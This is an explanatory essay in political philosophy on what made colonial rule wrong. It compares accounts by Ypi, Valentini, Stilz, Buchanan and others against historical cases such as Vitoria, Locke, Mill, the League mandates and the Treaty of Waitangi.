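# What Made Colonial Rule Wrong: The Competing Philosophical Accounts

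## The question and the distinctions it needs

Colonial rule is the subjection of one people to the political control of another, usually in a separate territory. European states ruled much of the Americas, Asia and Africa in this way between the early sixteenth century and the decades after the Second World War, and Japan did the same in Korea and Taiwan. Colonial powers killed, enslaved and robbed many of the people they governed, and often excused this with a theory of racial superiority. Philosophers agree that all this was wrong, but they disagree about whether colonial subjects would still have had a complaint if a colonial power had stopped the killing, robbery and enslavement and gone on ruling.

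Massimo Renzo argues in *Why Colonialism is Wrong* (2019) that colonized people would plainly have a grievance even under kind rulers, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Laura Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), doubts that colonial rule involves any special wrong beyond the familiar ones. If colonialism was wrong only because of the crimes committed under it, then a foreign government that avoided those crimes would do no wrong, and the old promise of a "civilizing" empire failed only in how it was carried out. Weltman points out in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026) that some people still want to defend that kind of empire because it could promote justice.

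### What counts as colonial rule

Much of the current debate starts from *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), an article by the political theorist Lea Ypi. It adopts the definition already in common use, in which one people both subjugates another and takes political and economic control of all or part of a dependent territory. "People" here means a political collective, so the definition covers the subjugation of an indigenous society without a state but not a quarrel between families or trading firms.

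Ypi distinguishes three forms of colonialism. In settler colonialism, migrants build a new community on the territory and stay dependent on the mother country. In Virginia, for example, James I's charter let English colonists settle and mine but required them to send a fifth of their gold and silver to the king. Commercial colonialism involves little settlement, because the colonizer mainly wants goods and resources. *Justice and Colonialism* (Moore 2016) recounts how the British East India Company began as a joint-stock company with a trade monopoly and gradually came to exercise jurisdiction over most of the Indian subcontinent. Civilizing colonialism is named for its declared purpose of educating peoples whom the colonizers called barbarian. France professed this aim in West Africa and Indochina in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A territory could pass through more than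 one of these forms.

Colonial rule also varied in who did the day-to-day governing. Under direct rule the colonial power governs through its own administration, as Britain did in India between the rebellions of 1857 and independence in 1947. Under indirect rule it works through local rulers. Frederick Lugard, who led the British conquest of northern Nigeria, attacked Kano and Sokoto in 1903 and then governed through the emirs he had defeated. According to Country Studies' *Frederick Lugard*, the British would confirm an emir in office if he accepted their authority, abandoned the slave trade and cooperated with their officials. The American Historical Association's *England's Indirect Rule in Its African Colonies* explains that those officials worked behind the scenes, could veto decisions, and sometimes appointed a "chief" where a society had no clear hierarchy. Müller-Crepon's *Continuity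 or Change?* (2020) found that British governments in Africa ruled more indirectly than French ones, which had a more centralized plan and more administrators to carry it out. A farmer near Sokoto may seldom have met a British official, but the veto still gave foreigners final control, which is enough for colonial rule on the definition above.

The meaning of "colonialism" has been less settled than the definition suggests. Sultan (2024), in *What Is Colonialism?*, traces the word through the career of Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister. In 1908 the British used "colony" for self-governing places like Canada and Australia, not for India, and Indian politicians asked for the same status. The young Nehru told his father that, according to a British weekly, Indians would need at least "a few million years" to reach "the colonial standard". By the 1950s the meaning had nearly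 reversed, and "colonialism" mainly meant European domination of Asians and Africans.

Even then, people disagreed about what counted as colonialism. At the 1955 Bandung Conference of Asian and African states, the Sri Lankan prime minister, John Kotelawala, asked whether Hungary, Poland and the other countries under Soviet control were not colonies as much as any territory in Africa. Nehru called Soviet domination objectionable but would not call it colonialism, because these were recognized sovereign states. The delegates agreed to condemn "colonialism in all its manifestations", a phrase each side could interpret as it liked. Sultan sees in such disputes both the claim that "colonialism" names a form of rule, which could occur anywhere, and the claim that it refers to a particular history, the expansion of Europe and the unequal world it produced.

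Philosophers have mostly focused on the form of rule. Their accounts can therefore be applied to many different regimes, but they also leave Kotelawala's question open. Moore and Renzo both doubt that any set of conditions can classify every historical case correctly, and Moore warns that grouping such different regimes under a single heading can hide injustices peculiar to one of them.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

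The question of what was wrong with colonial rule involves at least four questions. One is whether colonial rule is wrong per se, that is, because of what it is, even without the atrocities that went with it. Otherwise it is contingently wrong, that is, wrong only because of injustices that accompanied it and could in principle have been absent. A contingent wrong can still be grave. Someone can hold that every colonial regime in history was an abomination and that the wrong was contingent each time, because nothing in the idea of foreign rule made the abominations necessary. A per se account fails if there is even one case of colonial rule, real or imagined, without the alleged wrong.

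Whether the wrong is distinctive is a separate question. A distinctive wrong sets colonial rule apart from other injustices, so the hard cases are those most like it, such as apartheid, annexation and home-grown dictatorship. Renzo rejects one account because it applies equally well to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, and he does not regard Crimea as a colony. Ypi sets a weaker standard. She calls colonialism distinctive within a class of unequal political relationships that includes apartheid, but it differs from the others only in that the unequal parties are peoples with their own territories.

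Another question is which wrong is fundamental. *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism* (Agrawal and Buchanan 2025) defines this as the wrong from which the other serious wrongs derive, or which violates a more basic moral principle than they do. The fundamental wrong need not be the most severe. A contemptuous belief, for example, might be the source of the other wrongs and still do less harm than the forced labour it excuses.

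Two decades of Spanish rule cut the indigenous population of Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, from 250,000 to 15,000, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* entry. The destruction of a people is a strong candidate for the worst thing colonial powers did. But it does not explain what makes colonial rule wrong per se, because the British governed northern Nigeria through its emirs without exterminating the population, and that was still colonial rule. It is not a distinctively colonial wrong either, since governments have also massacred their own citizens. And it may not be the fundamental wrong, since on one account Spanish contempt for the native Americans came before the deaths. The Spanish had concluded from habits such as nakedness and alleged cannibalism that native Americans could not recognize natural law (the moral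 rules that any reasonable person was supposed to grasp), and they used this conclusion to justify enslaving them.

Weltman accuses Agrawal and Buchanan of criticizing three earlier accounts as theories of colonialism's fundamental wrong when those accounts were about its wrongness per se. He also notes that a per se wrong need not be unique to colonialism. Every colonial government might deny its subjects an equal say, but so might many governments that rule only their own people.

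### Peoples, persons and partial wrongs

Anticolonial movements usually complained that colonial rule denied collective self-determination, which means a people governing itself through its own institutions and decisions. Renzo illustrates the idea with a couple who decide together how to raise their children and an outsider who forces a different choice on them. Even if the husband had preferred that choice all along, he still has a complaint, because he wanted the family to make the decision. A colonized people could make the same complaint about a good law that many of them might have voted for, because they did not get to vote on it.

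The analogy leaves open who suffers the wrong. A right to self-determination belongs to a people as a group and does not reduce to each member's right to run his or her own life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* entry explains. Some theorists accept that a group can have value apart from any good it does its members, but many philosophers in the colonialism debate hold some version of normative individualism, the view that groups matter morally only because of what they do for individual people. On this view, if a people has suffered a wrong, some persons must have been treated worse because of it. The view does not defend selfishness, or deny that nations exist or that people care about them.

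Valentini uses an example to show what the requirement rules out. A tyranny's officials bitterly oppose a takeover by another state, while its subjects favour the takeover because they expect to live better. If a state's will counted for its own sake, the takeover would wrong the state, whatever its subjects thought. An individualist gives the officials' objection no weight, because they have no legitimate interest in preserving a tyranny.

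An individualist can still believe in self-determination, since individuals can have an interest of their own in making decisions jointly, as the husband in the family example does with his wife. So an individualist who objects to benign colonial rule must name something that individual subjects lose under it, even when their rights are safe and their incomes are rising. The main candidates in the literature are equal terms of association, authorship of one's institutions, land, freedom from domination, a share in the agency of one's political community, and respect. Some philosophers think none of them succeeds.

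Finding such a loss would not settle whether a given colonial regime was unjustified overall. Philosophers call an act "pro tanto" wrong, or wrong in one respect, when there is a real moral objection to it that other considerations might outweigh. One of Valentini's everyday examples is jumping a queue in Britain. Suppose the person who jumps it is carrying a bleeding child to a doctor. Most people would say that he should go ahead but owes those behind him an apology or at least an explanation, which he would not owe if he had done nothing to them. In the same way, foreign rule that ended a famine or a massacre might be wrong in one respect and defensible overall. Ypi claims that there is always an objection to colonial rule, but she deliberately leaves aside cases in which benign colonial rule would have freed people from oppression at home. How much the objection weighs against a rescue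 is a separate and harder question.

### Why philosophers imagine benign empires

Colonial rule has always involved crimes such as murder and theft, so philosophers imagine a case without them. In Valentini's example, Sweden takes over Canada peacefully but without asking Canadians. The new government is reasonably just. It protects civil liberties, makes social services easily accessible to everyone, and gives Canadians the same right as Swedes to take part in decisions. Many people still feel that something is wrong with this. If they are right, murder and theft cannot explain why, because the example includes neither.

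Moore also tries the subtraction in the other direction, removing imperial rule but keeping the exploitation. She imagines a colony exploited first by the imperial power and then, after independence, by local elites. If exploitation were the whole objection to empire, independence would have changed nothing that matters morally. She finds that hard to believe, and concludes that exploitation, though a serious wrong of colonial rule, was probably not its central one.

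The approach here is to grant the apologist the rosiest possible description of colonial government and see whether an objection survives. *On Relational Injustice*, an article in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, sets aside whether colonialism did more good than harm and argues that the historical cases were wrong even if it did. Anyone can make that argument while thinking it absurd to claim that real empires were beneficial on balance. Butt (2013), in *Colonialism and Postcolonialism*, describes the actual record as one of genocide, slavery, rape, torture, the break-up of families, and the disappearance of whole peoples, including the Parlevar of Tasmania. He adds that a net benefit, if someone could show one, would justify colonialism only on the crudest consequentialist view, which considers only the total of good and bad results.

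Ypi concedes that an account of colonial brutality would capture most of the wrong. She goes further because such an account would leave subtler forms of colonial rule unchallenged. A regime that avoided brutality could cite the account in its own defence.

Valentini identifies a weakness in this method. Real takeovers tend to be predatory and violent, so a blanket rule against them is good policy. People whose moral sense was formed by such cases may mistakenly object to the Swedes out of habit, in a situation that will never arise. Discomfort about the Canadian case is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it becomes stronger if someone can say what the Canadians have lost.

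## Defences and criticisms of colonial rule before 2013

Defenders of real empires claimed that colonial rule could be innocent long before philosophers imagined benign empires. From the sixteenth century on, several European writers condemned massacre and robbery but argued that Europeans could rightfully acquire land, trade or political power overseas. Listing colonial crimes does not refute their arguments, so anyone who thinks colonial rule is wrong in itself has to find a mistake in them.

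### Land and trade

In January 1539 the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria gave a lecture, *On the American Indians*, about whether Spain had any right to rule in the New World. He had heard of so many massacres and plunderings that he thought there was room for doubt. He rejected several popular justifications for Spanish rule. He held that native Americans were not of unsound mind, and that neither sin nor unbelief could deprive them of their property or their princes of authority.

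But Vitoria also thought that Spain could have gained power lawfully by defending its people's rights to travel and trade. In his view, Spaniards may travel and live among native Americans if they do no harm, just as the French may not keep harmless Spaniards out of France. They may also trade, bringing goods the natives lack and taking away gold and silver. If native rulers try to stop them, the Spaniards must first use persuasion. If the rulers answer with force, the Spaniards may defend themselves, build forts and, if they have been wronged, go to war. If nothing less will make them safe, they may seize the natives' cities and subjugate the people.

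Vitoria attached conditions that would have ruled out much of the actual conquest. If native people attacked out of a reasonable fear of armed and powerful strangers, the Spaniards could defend themselves but could not go on to take cities or property. Nor could Spain use fraud or invent a cause for war. The weakness of his argument is the right to trade itself, which let one side insist on a relationship the other did not want. The right was mutual in theory, but the Aztecs had no means of enforcing it in Spain. Gregg (2024), in *Vitoria's cosmopolitan potential realized*, finds a similar conflict between the lecture's assertion of moral equality and the real inequality between the conquistadors and the people they conquered.

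Settlers needed land as well as trade. In the *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke started from the premise that God gave the earth to everyone in common, and argued that people could come to own parts of it through labour. People own their own work, so they acquire whatever they mix it with, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others. An Indian who kills a deer therefore owns the deer. But land becomes property only when someone tills and improves it, so he does not own the forest he hunts in, and a family that plants "some in-land, vacant places of America" does not wrong him.

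Locke thought that everyone gained when someone enclosed land. He reckoned that ten enclosed acres supply as much as a hundred left to nature, so a man who encloses ten in effect gives ninety to mankind. He considered that estimate low, and asked whether a thousand acres of wild America could provide for people as well as ten in Devonshire.

Native Americans did farm. Ypi mentions the well-known story that they saved the first colonists at Jamestown and Plymouth from starvation by bringing them corn and teaching them to plant it. Locke also applied a different rule in England, where no one could enclose part of a common without the other commoners' consent, because it was the joint property of the country or the parish. A hunting ground that a native nation used under its own customs looks much like an English common, but Locke treated it as open to anyone who would farm it.

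The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel applied similar reasoning to whole nations. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), he argued that if every people lived by hunting, fishing and wild fruits, the earth could not feed a tenth of its inhabitants, so no nation may keep more land than it needs and can settle and cultivate. He wrote that the peoples of North America "rather ranged through than inhabited" their land, while Europeans were "too closely pent up at home", so colonists could lawfully confine the Indians to a smaller area. But he called Spain's seizure of Peru and Mexico, which he regarded as civilized empires, a notorious usurpation. He also praised the Puritans and William Penn for buying land from the Indians, although his theory allowed them to take some of it without payment.

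As Ypi points out, a defender of settlement can accept that hunters and herders were entitled to some land and still ask them to make room for needy newcomers. Replying that they had their own ways of using land is therefore not enough. Recent theorists of territory try to explain why a people may sometimes refuse. But even if newcomers have a claim to land, that claim does not justify colonial rule. A hungry migrant may be entitled to a field without gaining authority over the neighbours or a right to place the field under his former king's rule. Vattel moved quickly from settlement to rule, stating that a distant country in which a nation settles a colony naturally becomes part of that nation's state.

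### Government for the good of the governed

Defenders of British rule in India needed a different argument, because nobody could describe its population as a few wandering tribes. John Stuart Mill, who had worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, supplied one. In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, an extract from an essay of 1859, he gave two reasons why civilized states need not treat "barbarians" as they treat each other. The first was that international rules depend on reciprocity, and barbarians could not be relied on to keep any rules. The second was that barbarians were at a stage when conquest and subjection by foreigners was likely to benefit them, because independence generally impeded their improvement. Vitoria had discussed a similar claim about native Americans' incapacity only for the sake of argument, but Mill, as Ypi observes, had no doubt about it.

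Mill thought there were moral limits on what colonizers could do. He wrote that "barbarians have no rights as a nation", except a right to treatment that would fit them to become one "at the earliest possible period". In his view, the ordinary morality between individuals also applied to barbarians. Conquest for plunder violates these limits, and so does foreign rule that continues after its subjects can govern themselves.

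Mill's evidence was the Roman Empire. He asked whether it would have been better for Gaul and Spain never to have belonged to it. Even if it would not have been, the benefits took generations to arrive and did nothing for the Gauls whom Caesar killed or enslaved. Mill also left open who would decide when a people was ready for independence. If the colonizer decides, and profits from the colony, it always has a reason to conclude that the people are not ready.

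After the First World War the victorious powers gave part of that job to the League of Nations. Article 22 of the League's Covenant placed former German and Ottoman territories under "mandates", on the ground that their peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves". It called the well-being and development of these peoples "a sacred trust of civilization" and made "advanced nations" their tutors on the League's behalf.

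Article 22 made the amount of foreign control depend on a people's supposed stage of development. Some formerly Ottoman communities were provisionally recognized as independent nations, with a foreign power to advise them, and their wishes had to be a principal consideration in choosing that power. In Central Africa, the foreign power ran the administration but had to guarantee freedom of conscience and prohibit abuses such as the slave trade. South West Africa and certain Pacific islands could be governed as part of the foreign power's own territory. The article did not require anyone to consult the Africans or the Pacific islanders about who should rule them.

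Each ruling power had to send the League of Nations an annual report, which a permanent commission examined. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, notes that the commission often included former colonial administrators but did investigate and publicize abuses. She places it in a longer movement for colonial reform. The British Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society, for example, campaigned against lynching and forced labour without questioning colonialism itself. A French critic of forced labour said in 1934 that he accepted the general justice of colonization and wanted to "purify it of all that soils it".

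At its final session, the League of Nations' Assembly praised its own mandate system. Its *Resolution on Mandates* (1946) recalled how the League had helped Iraq progress from a mandate to complete independence. The League had made the welfare of subject peoples the official test of foreign rule, which gave them grounds to condemn a bad administration but not to object to a good one.

### Kant, the United Nations and Plamenatz

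Immanuel Kant attacked the argument from trade in the 1790s. He agreed with Vitoria that strangers may approach a foreign people and propose trade or other dealings, and that their hosts should not treat them as enemies for trying, but he held that the hosts may decline. Ypi, who builds her own account of colonialism on these remarks, quotes his complaint that for the commercial states of Europe, visiting foreign peoples was "tantamount to conquering them". In the East Indies they brought in soldiers under the pretext of setting up trading posts, then oppressed the inhabitants and incited wars between local states. Kant thought that China and Japan were wise to restrict such visitors after experience of them.

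He also rejected Vattel's conclusion about land. He held that Europeans could settle on land that herders or hunters depended on only by contract, and only if the contract did not take advantage of the inhabitants' ignorance. By this standard, a trader wrongs a herding people if he persuades it to sign away its pasture in a document it does not understand, even if he uses no violence.

Kant's objections apply most strongly to how colonial rule began. They apply less to a colony whose founders obtained honest consent, or to the grandchildren of a conquered people who live under a government that has since become fair. Conquest alone also poorly explains why colonial powers had to leave. Stilz points out that France conquered Normandy and Languedoc in the thirteenth century, and that hardly any modern state was founded without injustice. Few people think that France must therefore give up Normandy.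 She concludes that something must have been wrong with the continuing relationship between colonizer and colony, however it started.

The idea that some peoples were not ready for independence outlasted the League of Nations. In a United Nations committee, the Iranian delegate recalled that several powers from outside Africa and Asia had for years wanted to make independence depend on a territory's economic, social and educational level. On 14 December 1960, the UN General Assembly (1960) rejected that condition in its declaration on colonial independence, stating that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

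The UN General Assembly also called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of dependent territories "without any conditions or reservations". This leaves little room for delay even by a colonial power that honestly believed its subjects unprepared, though the word "pretext" alone might seem to rule out only insincere reasons. One practical argument for such a strict rule is that a colonial power that neglects to build schools could otherwise cite the shortage of educated people as a reason to stay.

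According to the United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), the British delegate accepted in the debate before the vote that colonialism was out of date in so far as it meant permanent subjection, but insisted that the right path to independence varied from one territory to another. Australia and New Zealand agreed with Britain that colonialism was a necessary transitional phase. Forty-three Asian and African states sponsored the declaration, which passed by 89 votes to none. Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal, Spain, Australia, South Africa, the Dominican Republic and the United States abstained, while New Zealand voted in favour.

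The UN General Assembly's declaration established a political principle but not a philosophical theory. The Assembly condemned "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" together as a denial of human rights, and did not say whether subjugation without exploitation would still be wrong.

John Plamenatz, a political theorist at Oxford, gave a reason for thinking so in *On Alien Rule and Self-Government*, published the same year. He argued that if governments ought to be responsible to the people they govern, then one people must not impose its rule on another. Stilz quotes his claim that "Alien rule and democracy are clearly incompatible." This is a problem for Mill's position, because good administration does not make a government answerable to its subjects. Stilz thinks it debatable whether an independent India in the 1890s would have protected human rights any better than the British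 did. On the democratic view, British rule was wrong either way, because Indians had no say in the laws they lived under.

Plamenatz's argument has two limits. It applies equally to a domestic dictatorship, so it is not an objection to foreign rule in particular. A colonizer could also try to answer it by giving its subjects the vote, as the Swedes do in Valentini's imaginary takeover of Canada. If something is still wrong with that takeover, the lack of a vote cannot explain it.

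### Legitimate states and collective rights

In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), Allen Buchanan, who later co-wrote *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, asked when a state is morally justified in exercising political power over a population. As Stilz sets out his answer, the state must do a credible job of protecting at least the most basic human rights of everyone under its power, by means that themselves respect human rights. The basic rights include life, physical security, subsistence, freedom from enslavement, due process, freedom of religion, expression and association, and freedom from persecution on grounds such as race. An undemocratic state can meet this standard if democracy is infeasible or would endanger other rights.

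On this theory, a group may claim self-determination as a remedy for serious and persistent injustice. The people of the Congo Free State clearly had such a claim. Officials of its ruler, King Leopold of Belgium, held families hostage until the men brought in their quota of wild rubber, and Stilz reports that up to half of the inhabitants died under his rule. The subjects of most other colonies would also have a claim, since nearly all colonies practised systematic racial discrimination. But if a colonial government reformed itself thoroughly enough, its subjects would have no claim to independence.

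Stilz doubts that a further rule of Buchanan's, which might seem to prevent this, would protect many colonized peoples. Under that rule, a state is illegitimate if it came into being by unjustly destroying or displacing a legitimate one. Suppose a European power overthrew an African kingdom in 1890. The kingdom had a working system of government but kept slaves, so it failed Buchanan's test of legitimacy. The rule does not apply, because the conqueror did not displace a legitimate state. Even if the kingdom had passed, its claim might still fail, because Buchanan suggested a cut-off date of 1945 for such claims and European powers had acquired their colonies before then.

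Relaxing the rule to cover the kingdom creates a different problem. Ypi argues that calling a takeover a usurpation requires knowing what entitled the previous rulers to their position. If they were entitled to it because they protected rights, then peoples whose rulers did not are open to a civilizing mission. If their entitlement came from something else, such as a people's claim to govern itself, then the wrong of usurpation rests on that claim, which Buchanan's theory has not explained. A committed follower of Buchanan could accept that a colonizer who respects rights does no wrong, but Stilz expects most people to find this hard to believe.

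Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman tried to supply the missing claim in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009). They argued that decolonization concerned a right that belonged to colonized peoples as groups, and that no collection of individual rights could replace it. If Britain had given every adult in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, an equal vote in elections to the Westminster parliament around 1950, each person would have had the same democratic rights as a voter in Leeds. But the Gold Coast had less than a tenth of Britain's population, so British voters could have outvoted its people on every question, including independence. Those who demanded independence claimed a right for the people of the Gold Coast to decide such questions among themselves, and no inhabitant could hold or exercise that right alone.

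Altman and Wellman gave the right to refuse foreign rule to groups that are able and willing to perform the basic functions of a state, above all protecting human rights. They could therefore object to Sweden taking over Canada even if the Swedes would govern just as well as the Canadians. Their position is weaker where a colonized people does not yet have institutions that can protect rights, because the right then depends on the kind of readiness that colonial powers claimed to be waiting for. They also had to explain to normative individualists why a group's right should matter to its members. They answered that overriding a competent group disrespects the people whose efforts make its institutions work. This answer fits the Canadians well enough, but it is harder to apply to people whose colonial rulers never let them run any institutions.

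## Unequal terms of association: Ypi's account, 2013

Altman and Wellman's argument applies to peoples who can already run a decent state. Ypi looks for a complaint that any colonized people could make, however it governed itself before. She argues that colonial rule is wrong because it creates and upholds a political association between colonizer and colonized that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. She does not appeal to a people's right to its territory, because she thinks defenders of empire could accept most theories of such rights. She also does not appeal to nationalism, the view that cultural groups have a claim to govern themselves.

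### What peoples owe each other when they meet

Ypi builds on Kant's remarks about visitors and hosts. She argues that when two peoples first make contact, they must not treat each other with hostility and must communicate as equals. They must also set up a political association whose rules reflect the same equality.

Suppose a people from the coast sends boats up a river where another people fishes and farms. The newcomers may not seize the landing place, and the residents may not attack them for arriving. Each side has to listen to what the other wants from the river and give it equal weight. Reciprocity means that the claims granted to each side should be proportionate. If the newcomers may sell their goods upstream, for example, the residents should have comparable access to the coast. Because neither side can fairly judge its own case, they need a common body to settle disputes.

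This common body need not be a state. Ypi leaves open how much it should do, how it should make decisions democratically, and what principles of distribution it should follow. A council that meets twice a year to allot fishing might be enough for the two peoples on the river, while peoples who share a town would need more. The association's members must keep an equal share in writing its rules and be able to understand the reasons for them. It must also stay open to newcomers.

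In Ypi's view, the duty to associate comes before anyone's claim to land. She treats the territorial claims of residents and newcomers alike as unsettled until a fair body exists to judge them, though everyone keeps other rights, such as the right to life. A people that wants nothing from strangers might ask why it must negotiate common rules with them when they arrive. Ypi replies that human circumstances constantly lead people to seek dealings with others, including a share of distant land and resources, and that one side cannot fairly decide the terms alone. This reply is more convincing when the newcomers need something essential, such as water, than when they only want a new market.

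### Making the rules and running the association

An association can be wrong because one side imposed the original rules on the other, or because its institutions give some members less say than others. Ypi thinks colonial rule always involves the first kind of wrong, and that most historical colonies plainly involved both.

Valentini gives an example of each wrong without the other. In her imaginary Swedish takeover, Canadians end up with the same rights as Swedes, so any fault lies in how the union came about. In her opposite case, a man voluntarily becomes the slave of a kind master. He is no worse off, but his master makes the final decisions. The colonial equivalent would be a people that freely accepted a foreign governor and then had no further say. So a colonizer cannot excuse a conquest by pointing to the fair laws that followed, or unequal government by pointing to an old treaty.

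Ypi accepts that a wrongful founding can cease to matter once the wronged group's position has changed so much that the principles it lives under genuinely follow its will, and the effects of the unequal start have disappeared. Her example is Guadeloupe and Martinique, former French colonies in the Caribbean whose inhabitants are now French citizens with full political rights and representatives in both houses of parliament. She believes they suffer no colonial injustice today. By contrast, she thinks independence did not restore justice in those former French colonies in Africa that still depend on France in almost all economic and political matters, a relationship often called "Françafrique".

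On this view, independence is neither necessary nor sufficient to end colonial wrong. Ypi explains the demand for it historically, saying that colonial oppression was so brutal that its victims saw a complete break as the only plausible way forward. Altman and Wellman's followers will find this account too weak. If an equal vote at Westminster would not have satisfied the people of the Gold Coast, it is unclear why an equal vote in Paris should satisfy Guadeloupeans, who are also a small minority of the electorate. Ypi can answer that many Guadeloupeans may want to remain French, but that answer relies more on their wishes than on their equal voting rights.

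### Offers, threats and refusals

Ypi argues that even if peoples have a duty to associate, one people may not force another to fulfill it. Vitoria had allowed something similar when he held that Spaniards who met with violence could make war for the right to trade. In Ypi's example, Susan has a duty to form an association with Lina, and they need to talk to work out fair terms, but Lina refuses. Susan may not assault Lina to make her talk, because they would then no longer be deliberating as equals, and Lina would not have an equal say in any terms they reached.

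Ypi thinks that an offer backed by force is a threat, even if the association it promises would be fair. A people that resists it does no injustice and does not need to prove that it owns the land, because it can appeal to other rights, such as self-defence.

A fair founding therefore requires the consent of the people receiving the offer. Ypi calls consent an imperfect guide to what people really want, since they can consent to a manipulative offer. She says she would accept a better test if there were one.

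Lina may still be behaving badly. Ypi holds that a people can commit a moral wrong by turning down a fair and reciprocal offer, but that this does not entitle anyone to use force. Similarly, a man who refuses to speak to a brother who wants to make peace may be at fault, but the brother may not lock him in a room until he listens. Visitors may instead use moral pressure, provided that they negotiate in good faith.

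Ypi finds it easier to say what good faith excludes than what it involves. It excludes, for example, the way Europeans often bargained with people who had come to depend on goods they had introduced, such as alcohol, or guns that started arms races between neighbouring tribes. It also matters who applies the pressure, because when a people with warships offshore tells its hosts that they have a duty to cooperate, the hosts may reasonably take this as a threat.

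If the residents keep refusing to negotiate, Ypi allows visitors who are destitute and unarmed to use some of the land and resources, as long as they respect the residents' other rights. She compares this to the old legal right of necessity, which let people in urgent need take what belonged to others. A lost climber, for example, may break into a cabin to survive a storm but does not become its owner. The visitors' use of the land is likewise provisional, and they cannot found a government on it or shut out other newcomers, both of which settler colonies did.

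Requiring consent seems to condemn ordinary states too, since few citizens of any country ever agreed to its government. Ypi replies that colonial rule is like a forced marriage, whereas citizens are more like children in a family. Children do not choose their family either, but they grow up to take charge of the household. Citizens are likewise equally subject to the laws and equally able to change them. Ypi condemns a state for the same reason as a colony if a powerful group imposed it on a weaker one and the inequality persists. Her defense of ordinary states therefore depends on equal power over the laws. But a colonizer could also grant that power after a conquest, so she has to appeal to consent again to condemn the conquest.

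### The Treaty of Waitangi

On 6 February 1840, Māori chiefs and William Hobson, a naval captain acting for Queen Victoria, signed a treaty at Waitangi in the north of New Zealand, which Britain went on to annex. The treaty's English and Māori texts differ on who would govern. This casts doubt on whether it was the kind of agreement Ypi asks for, even though the two peoples met, talked and appeared to settle terms. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, prints both texts on its *English text* page. It includes a translation of the Māori by Hugh Kawharu, a former Tribunal member, who tried to show how Māori would have understood what they signed.

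| Subject | English text | Māori text, in Kawharu's translation |
|---|---|---|
| What the chiefs give the Queen | "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" over their territories | "complete government" over their land |
| What the Queen guarantees | "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of lands, forests, fisheries and other property | "unqualified exercise" of chieftainship over lands, villages and treasures |
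| Sale of land | The Queen gets an exclusive right of first purchase | The chiefs will sell land to the Queen at an agreed price |
| What Māori people receive | The rights and privileges of British subjects | The same rights and duties as the people of England |

In the English text the chiefs give up sovereignty and keep their property. In the Māori text they keep both their property and their authority as chiefs, and Ypi observes that unqualified chieftainship is very close to what people would now call sovereignty. Each side could therefore believe that it held the final power to govern. Kawharu adds that nothing in the signatories' experience could have led them to understand *kawanatanga*, the Māori word for "government", as sovereignty. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Te Tiriti o Waitangi*, only 39 chiefs signed the English version, at two places, and by far the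 most signatures are on copies in Māori.

The chiefs also heard the treaty explained. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) recounts that Hobson and his agents had the Māori text read out the day before the signing and said it gave Britain power to control British subjects and so protect Māori. They did not explain that Britain also meant to make and enforce law over Māori. The chiefs asked for assurances that the Governor would be their equal, and they signed on that basis. The Tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed in the north that February agreed to share power but did not cede sovereignty. The NZ Herald notes that this reversed statements in the Tribunal's earlier reports.

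Ypi thinks the texts differ enough to cast suspicion on the British negotiators, but her argument does not depend on their having been dishonest. Even if the translator made an innocent mistake, the chiefs had not agreed to live under British law, so Britain was acting alone when it claimed the right to rule them.

In *There's no clash between Te Tiriti and the Treaty*, the historian and lawyer Ned Fletcher challenges the usual comparison of the Māori and English texts. He spent seven years studying what the drafters of the English text meant. He concluded that they wanted sovereignty mainly to govern British settlers and deal with foreign affairs, trade and conflicts between the races, and that they expected Māori to go on governing themselves. If he is right, the two sides agreed on much the same division of power, and the treaty comes closer to Ypi's standard than she supposes. His conclusion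 conflicts with the Tribunal's finding that Britain intended to acquire power over Māori too. Fletcher also did not study the Māori text or how the chiefs understood it, so his research alone cannot show that the two sides agreed.

Even on Fletcher's reading, colonial rule in New Zealand was unjust by Ypi's standard, though most of the injustice came after the agreement. He reports that 27,500 immigrants arrived between 1840 and 1852, and that by 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori. Legislators then repeatedly found new ways to help Europeans obtain Māori land. A fair agreement would not have excused this, because Ypi's standard also requires an association to be run on equal terms.

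### Penn, the Lenape and the Susquehannock

A defender of the colonizers might blame such failures on cultural differences. English settlers tended to think a buyer could own land outright, while indigenous peoples often saw deeds as provisional agreements about its use. If neither side could understand the other, perhaps neither negotiated unfairly. Ypi replies that some negotiations went well, such as those of William Penn, the Quaker founder of Pennsylvania, with the Lenape of the Delaware Valley and the Susquehannock to their west. She says that his settlers understood these peoples' customs well and had help from diplomats and mediators who attended public ceremonies and learned to interpret manners and gestures.

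In his 1681 *Letter from William Penn to the Kings of the Indians in Pennsylvania*, Penn deplored the injustice of earlier Europeans. He told the Lenape that the King of England had given him a great province in their part of the world, but he wished to enjoy it "with your Love and Consent". He was sometimes willing to revise terms. When other Lenape leaders turned out to have claims to land in the first deed, his agents negotiated a second one, which included freedom of travel and a yearly meeting to read the agreement aloud.

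But Spady (2004), in *Colonialism and the Discursive Antecedents of Penn's Treaty with the Indians*, points out that Penn had already sold thousands of acres of Lenape land and sent the first boatloads of colonists before he wrote the letter. The Lenape could bargain over the terms, but they could not realistically refuse a colony. By the standard Ypi applies to Susan and Lina, that is a serious defect, even though Penn was a pacifist who never planned a military conquest.

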